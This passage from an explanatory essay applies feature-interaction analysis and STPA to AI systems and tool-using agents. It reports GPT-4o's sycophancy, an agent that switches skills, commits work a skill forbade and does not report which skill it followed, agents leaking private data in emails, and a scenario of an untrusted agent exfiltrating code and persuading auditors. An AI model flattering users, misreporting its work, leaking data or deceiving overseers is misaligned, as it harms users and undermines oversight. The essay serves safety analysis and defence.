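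A hypothetical example shows how two changes that are harmless separately could do this together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher and another new signal scores it 1 point higher. If developers add only one new signal, with a fifth of the total weight, the primary signal has four fifths and the candid answer wins, by 0.8 to 0.6 against the thumbs signal or 0.8 to 0.2 against the other. If they add both, with a fifth each, the primary signal has three fifths and the flattering answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

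OpenAI tested the combined model before the release. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, as would be expected if a model flattered them. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

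Du Bousquet's team had missed telephone interactions because they lacked a written requirement, whereas OpenAI had a written requirement against sycophancy but no test for it. The missing test also weakens the claim that the changes were harmless separately. If nobody measured sycophancy in the combined model, the tests of each change may well have missed it too, and the thumbs signal alone might have caused most of it. OpenAI's account gives no measurements that would settle this.

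### The missing specification

The main objection to treating any of this as feature interaction is that a learned model usually has no specification for judging each output right or wrong, so the formal test from telephony has no requirement Pi to check. Kästner and colleagues, who reinterpret the captioning system as a case of feature interaction, raise this objection themselves. Developers use machine learning for captions because nobody can write down what makes a caption good.

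They contrast the captioner with a program that prepares tax returns. One component computes income, another computes deductions from it, and a third writes the return. Each component's output is right or wrong for the input it received, so an engineer can trace an error to its source. Fixing one component may expose a bug that was already in another. With the captioner, it is harder to tell which component caused an error and whether fixing a component will improve the captions.

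Accuracy scores are a poor substitute because the parts' scores do not determine the accuracy of the whole system. If two models are each right on 90% of inputs, both may be right on anywhere from 80% to 90% of them, depending on how often they make mistakes on the same inputs. The system's final answer may also be right when one model is wrong.

Kästner and colleagues reply that ordinary software also has weak specifications and engineers combine it anyway. Their example is a blog with two add-ons. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. A better specification would not easily fix this. Nobody could use both add-ons if each were allowed to assume that it receives the original post, and a developer whose add-on must allow for any earlier alteration can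 promise almost nothing about the result.

Engineers manage such cases in three ways that do not depend on complete specifications. They isolate components, as Android does by keeping apps out of each other's files. They test the whole system for properties that should always hold, for example that a caption is short whatever the detector finds. They also build in default resolutions, such as taking the lowest speed that any of a car's features requests. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the captioner's reranker is a resolution learned from data, since it might learn to give lower rankings to sentences that the other two models often get wrong.

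The reply is convincing as design advice, but each remedy has limits in these cases. Isolation worked for the radars, which were moved to separate frequencies. The captioning models were also isolated, exchanging only lists of words and sentences, but errors still passed from one to the next. In GPT-4o, every training change altered the same set of internal weights, so there were no separate parts to isolate. Learned resolutions can also create problems. Nushi and colleagues warn that when one component is tuned to compensate for another's errors, fixing those errors can cause new failures. System-level tests help only if somebody has decided what to test for, as OpenAI discovered.

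The reply is even less useful for assigning blame, because people who disagree about a caption may never agree on a specification for it. Kästner and colleagues say that engineers who disagree about ordinary software can, in principle, write the missing specification when they need it.

Developers can still measure interactions without a Pi, by comparing the effect of two changes together with the sum of their separate effects:

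interaction = gain(A and B) − gain(A) − gain(B)

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, made this kind of comparison for RAG systems. Three techniques that each improved the search results should together have improved them by 47%, but a system with all three improved them by only 17%. Levy and colleagues think the techniques' effects partly overlapped. There was almost no such loss in faithfulness, meaning how well the retrieved documents support the answer. The separate gains predicted a 28% improvement, and the best full system achieved 32%. Interactions between pairs of components explained less than 20% of the variation in faithfulness, the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

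Most of these interactions waste effort without endangering anyone, but one finding looks more like a hazard. Answers were most faithful when the checks for hallucination and answer quality were switched off, because a failed check could trigger a revision that threw away good evidence, in one case 14 of 15 passages. The method is also expensive. Eight stages with a few options each gave 30,720 possible systems, and testing them all would have cost about $600,000, so the researchers tested 167 and added smaller experiments. The formula also would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy if developers had applied it only to accuracy or user ratings.

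A written specification for a whole model can supply some of these missing measures. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and it released a set of tests that covers as many of the document's statements as possible. But such a document is far from a Pi that people could use to judge clearly whether each output complies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues asked three AI models to judge whether answers complied with an earlier version. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the principles differently. Zhang and colleagues also found contradictory principles that left a model with no compliant answer to some requests. The version that OpenAI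 describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, relies more on the model's judgement in situations that its instructions do not address, which makes compliance even harder to judge.

The Model Spec covers only the model. OpenAI notes that the product people use includes other layers, such as monitoring and memory. It has also said that memory helped make sycophancy worse in some cases.

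## AI agents that combine tools

The developers of the captioning system, the Uber test car and GPT-4o decided before release which parts would work together. In an agent, a language model makes much of that decision during the task. An agent plans its own steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a calendar or sending an email. After each call, the software adds the tool's output to the text that the model reads before it chooses the next call. One tool's output can therefore affect which tool runs next and what data it receives, even if the two tools' developers have never heard of each other. The model does much of the combining that engineers do in Zave's sum, B + F1 + F2 + F3, and it may combine the tools differently next time.

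The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets users add tools that the agent's developers never tested. Companies had been building agents and tools together and adjusting either one when something went wrong. Easterbrook and Payne point out in *Tool-space Interference* that this approach stops working once users can extend an agent themselves.

### Tools that get in each other's way

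Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (September 2025) introduces the term "tool-space interference" for cases where reasonable tools or agents make the whole system less effective because they are present together. The agent may take more steps, cost more, recover badly from errors or fail.

The main example is Magentic-One, a team of agents that write code, use a terminal, browse the web and read files. Suppose a developer adds an MCP server that gives the agents tools for using the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents can now reach GitHub through the browser, the terminal or the new server, and have to choose each time. Switching to another version of the code in the browser does not switch it in the terminal, so two agents can end up working on different versions.

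To see how common the conditions for interference were, the researchers launched servers from two public registries. After removing duplicates and servers that failed to start, they had 1,470. They found that:

- 775 tools had the same name as a tool on another server, and 32 servers had a tool called "search".
- Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. OpenAI advised developers to offer a model fewer than 20 at a time.
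- A typical tool returned about 98 tokens (words or pieces of words), but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5 could take in at once.
- Of 5,983 results that the servers had not marked as errors, 3,536 contained an error in the judgement of GPT-4.1. One told the agent to retry with "0 or fewer IDs".

The survey did not measure how much these conditions harm performance. For that, Microsoft cites other studies, in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85% and long responses lowered it by up to 91%. Those are worst cases from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers expected newer models to be less affected.

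The name "search" resembles the telephone's flash, a single signal with several meanings. Telephones had no spare signals, but software can fix the problem by putting the server's name in front of the tool's name, as the coding agent Claude Code does. Names such as "web_search" and "google_search" are harder to deal with. Each is unique, but either tool could answer the same request, so the ambiguity is in the user's words rather than the tool's name.

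Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) describes a vocabulary collision between extensions. A developer asks a coding agent to "set up auth". One extension can "manage authentication settings" and another can "configure identity and access", so both seem to fit the request. The model picks one, and its choice can change between runs.

Extensions can also give contradictory instructions. One might require version 3 of a software kit while the team's own file requires version 2. Each instruction may be right in its original context, but the agent cannot follow both. Other extensions compete to handle the same task, and all of them use up some of the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Microsoft reports, without giving data, that an extension that consistently helped when installed alone could do harm when installed with just one other. In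 its made-up example, two extensions improve results by 15% and 12% separately but only 10% together. The interaction is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, or −17 percentage points.

### Measurements from competing skills

*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements for skills, which are folders of written instructions that tell a coding agent how to do a kind of task. In one case, a project's skill for saving progress notes forbade the agent to commit anything to the code's version history. The agent obeyed when only that skill was installed. After the researchers added a similar skill, the agent used the new one, committed the work and did not mention which skill it had followed. It still saved the note, so it would have passed a test of whether it completed the task.

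The researchers repeated this comparison with 312 pairs of skills and three Claude models. Adding a similar skill reduced the share of runs that used the original by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points. The agents completed just as many tasks, but they met 5.6 percentage points fewer of the requirements that only the original skill contained. The new skill replaced the original in 113 runs, and the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only one of those runs.

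This is closer to a telephone feature interaction than the captioning errors were, because the skills contain written requirements and one skill changes whether the other runs. The match is still imperfect because the formal test assumes that a feature meets its requirement when it runs alone. Agents with only the original skill met just 57.3% of its main requirements, and adding the second skill made the original somewhat less reliable.

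Yan and colleagues also tested two ways to resolve conflicts between skills. The first was Claude Code's fixed rule that a user's personal skill replaces a project skill of the same name, but the models still opened the replaced skill's files in 29.2% of runs. The second, a guard, worked better. It blocked the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill and pointed it to the original, and the model switched in 96% of cases. The guard restored the lost requirements, but only because someone had specified which skill should take priority.

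### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines feature interaction research with STPA, the hazard analysis that starts from losses. Kästner and Kang, who had earlier written about the captioning system, also worked on the paper.

The paper's example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message. The user adds an "STD treatment appointment" at noon, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that reveals the medical appointment.

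Both tools worked correctly, since the calendar tool is supposed to return details and the email tool is supposed to send whatever text it receives. As in the endless loop of automatic replies, the violated requirement belongs to neither tool. But the model that combined them made a mistake when it wrote the email, because a careful assistant would have left the appointment out. This makes it a less pure case than the Mars Polar Lander.

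Such mistakes were common in older models. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Llama model on 20 realistic tasks, and each model included unnecessary personal data in more than 80% of its tool calls. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

To prevent the leak, Doshi and colleagues start with what the people affected value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another loss is late news of a change. The researchers then ask which behaviour could cause each loss and which losses are worth addressing. This is a shortened form of STPA, without the control diagram or the four kinds of unsafe control action. The analysis produces two requirements. Emails about an event must contain only essential details, with nothing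 private unless the user authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify the other attendees whenever it updates an event.

A model could interpret these requirements loosely, so the researchers turn them into rules that separate software can check at every tool call:

- **Data flow:** the details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain information that is private to its recipient.
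- **Call order:** after each `update_event`, the agent must immediately call `send_email` once for every attendee.

Under the data-flow rule, the software only needs to recognise that Bob is not invited to the appointment. It doesn't need to judge whether "STD treatment" is sensitive, which a model could get wrong.

The software can enforce such rules in four ways:

| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
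| Blocklist | Denies the action | Private data may not enter an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether an email may include private details |

All this depends on labels that mark which data is private and which tools send data out. MCP has only a few optional annotations, so Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every server to declare what its tools can do, how confidential their data is and how far to trust their output. Companies could probably trust such labels on their own tools, but labels on tools from an open market would need certification.

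The researchers checked the design in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email, but it found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants while following the rules.

This shows that the rules are consistent with useful work in the model, but gives little evidence of how they would perform in practice. The search would miss a leak that needs a longer sequence, and the model assumes that the labels are correct. The software to intercept real tool calls was planned but not yet built, so nobody had tested the safeguards on a working agent. The researchers also limited their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an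 agent that can do anything.

### Safeguards that interact

Two safeguards in the paper's examples conflict with each other, although the paper does not discuss conflicts between safeguards. The most conservative policy it mentions blocks `send_email` after the agent has called `list_events`, so that no calendar details can reach an email. Another rule requires an email for every update. Each is reasonable alone, but the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling clash. Once it has moved Bob's meeting, one safeguard requires an email to Bob and the other forbids it. Call screening and call forwarding conflict in the same way.

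If the block takes priority, Bob arrives at noon for a meeting that has moved. Reading the policy as a ban only on emails sent immediately after listing would not help. The email would then be allowed, because the update comes between the listing and the email, but the appointment would still be in the model's context.

Telephone engineers could often fall back on ending the call. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that blocking an action is likewise a safe default for rules about what an agent must never do. But blocking cannot satisfy a duty to send something. The software could permit the update only if the email would also be allowed, but blocking the update would leave the calendar clash in place. Removing unrelated events from the model's text before it writes the email is a better resolution, and Doshi and colleagues offer it as a more flexible alternative. The agent then has nothing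 private to reveal when it notifies Bob.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, tested a similar data-flow rule on working agents. In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary. The agent has permission for each call, but the salaries should not have left the company. Their software gives every piece of data a budget B, the set of places it may still go. When a tool t combines inputs x1 to xk into an output y, the new budget is

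B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x1) ∩ … ∩ B(xk)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's own description allows. The output can go only where every input could go, so a summary of salaries and public news can appear on the user's screen but not in an email.

Across five models, the rule cut the success rate of attempts to misuse data from 25–68% to under 5%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of ordinary tasks. But the results depended heavily on the tools' descriptions. In one comparison, the software blocked every attack when experts had written the descriptions, but only 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive. Because the software treats everything the model has read as a possible source of what the model writes, it also wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, or 20% if it cleared its records between tasks.

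### STPA inside an AI company

Mylius (2025) applied the method to a whole organisation in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The scenario came from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In it, an AI company uses an agent for its own research. The agent can edit the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The loss to prevent is the theft of intellectual property, and the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

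The control diagram includes the agent, the models that monitor it, the human auditors and the team that can shut it down. One unsafe control action is shutting the agent down too late after an attempt to send code out. Mylius traces this to pressure to finish valuable research and to security staff who lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. This can happen without any component breaking, but other scenarios involve a fault or a wrong assumption. In one, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks that it worked. In another, the agent persuades an auditor that suspicious work is safe, which requires a channel for persuasion and an auditor open to it.

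A test of the model alone would miss these causes, and addressing them would strengthen the safety case. But the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it does not show that STPA is better than other methods, and Mylius does not claim that it is. The analysis covers a hypothetical company and works through only four unsafe control actions in detail. As evidence that the method does not require many resources, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of ordinary online services, and Mylius recommends a similar one at an AI company.

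### How agents differ from features

Griffeth could list every pair of the telephone features she studied. With agents, the order and repetition of tool calls matter too. Three tools allow 3⁵ = 243 different sequences of five calls, and 30 tools allow 24.3 million, without counting differences in what the calls contain. The list of tools can also change. In Microsoft's survey, 226 servers declared that they could change their tools while running.

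STPA can handle part of this because analysts can write a constraint for a whole class of tools. For example, the constraint "No private data may enter a tool that sends data outside the company" also covers future tools, if they are labeled correctly. But a tool that makes a new kind of loss possible, such as one that can move money, requires a new analysis.

The same tools may also behave differently on each run. When Yan and colleagues repeated some runs under identical conditions, the runs matched on whether the agent used the original skill in 88.9% of comparisons. A developer therefore learns little from trying a combination once and seeing no problem. This variation matters less in STPA, which identifies commands that could lead to a hazard in some context, however rarely the model gives them. A rule that separate software enforces also applies on every run. But STPA does not estimate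 how often a hazard will occur, so developers still need repeated trials. *RL-STPA* (2026), a version for systems trained by trial and error, finds loss scenarios through experiments instead of deriving them from the control diagram.

A more basic difference is that the model itself may make mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that agents that get most individual tool calls right often fail the whole task. Ordinary errors may be enough to explain this, though it can look like a feature interaction. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Such a failure is not a component-interaction accident in Leveson's sense, because one of the parts made a mistake. STPA still covers it, since analysts ask what would happen if a controller gave the wrong command for any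 reason.

The same reasoning extends, up to a point, to a model that pursues the wrong aim. Mylius could analyse an untrustworthy agent without knowing its aim, because the diagram included the safeguards around it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also use STPA to look for ways people could lose control of AI systems. They stress that each AI might operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. But they state that their framework does not address alignment, the problem of giving a model the right aims, and they leave open whether it would work for AI more capable than people.

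Analysts can use STPA to find where a company needs a safeguard against such a model, but they still have to imagine what the model might do. Telephone features never searched for gaps in the network's rules, but a capable model with the wrong aim might. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore requires safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities at all times. If the model's capabilities exceed the safeguards, the company must strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. This requirement is sensible, but meeting it depends on measuring those capabilities correctly.

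Systems with several agents add further interactions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", even when one organisation controls them all. For example, agents built on similar models may make the same mistake and then confirm each other's answers. STPA can represent several controllers, as it does for a car, but Barrett and colleagues left systems with many AI agents or no single controller for later work.
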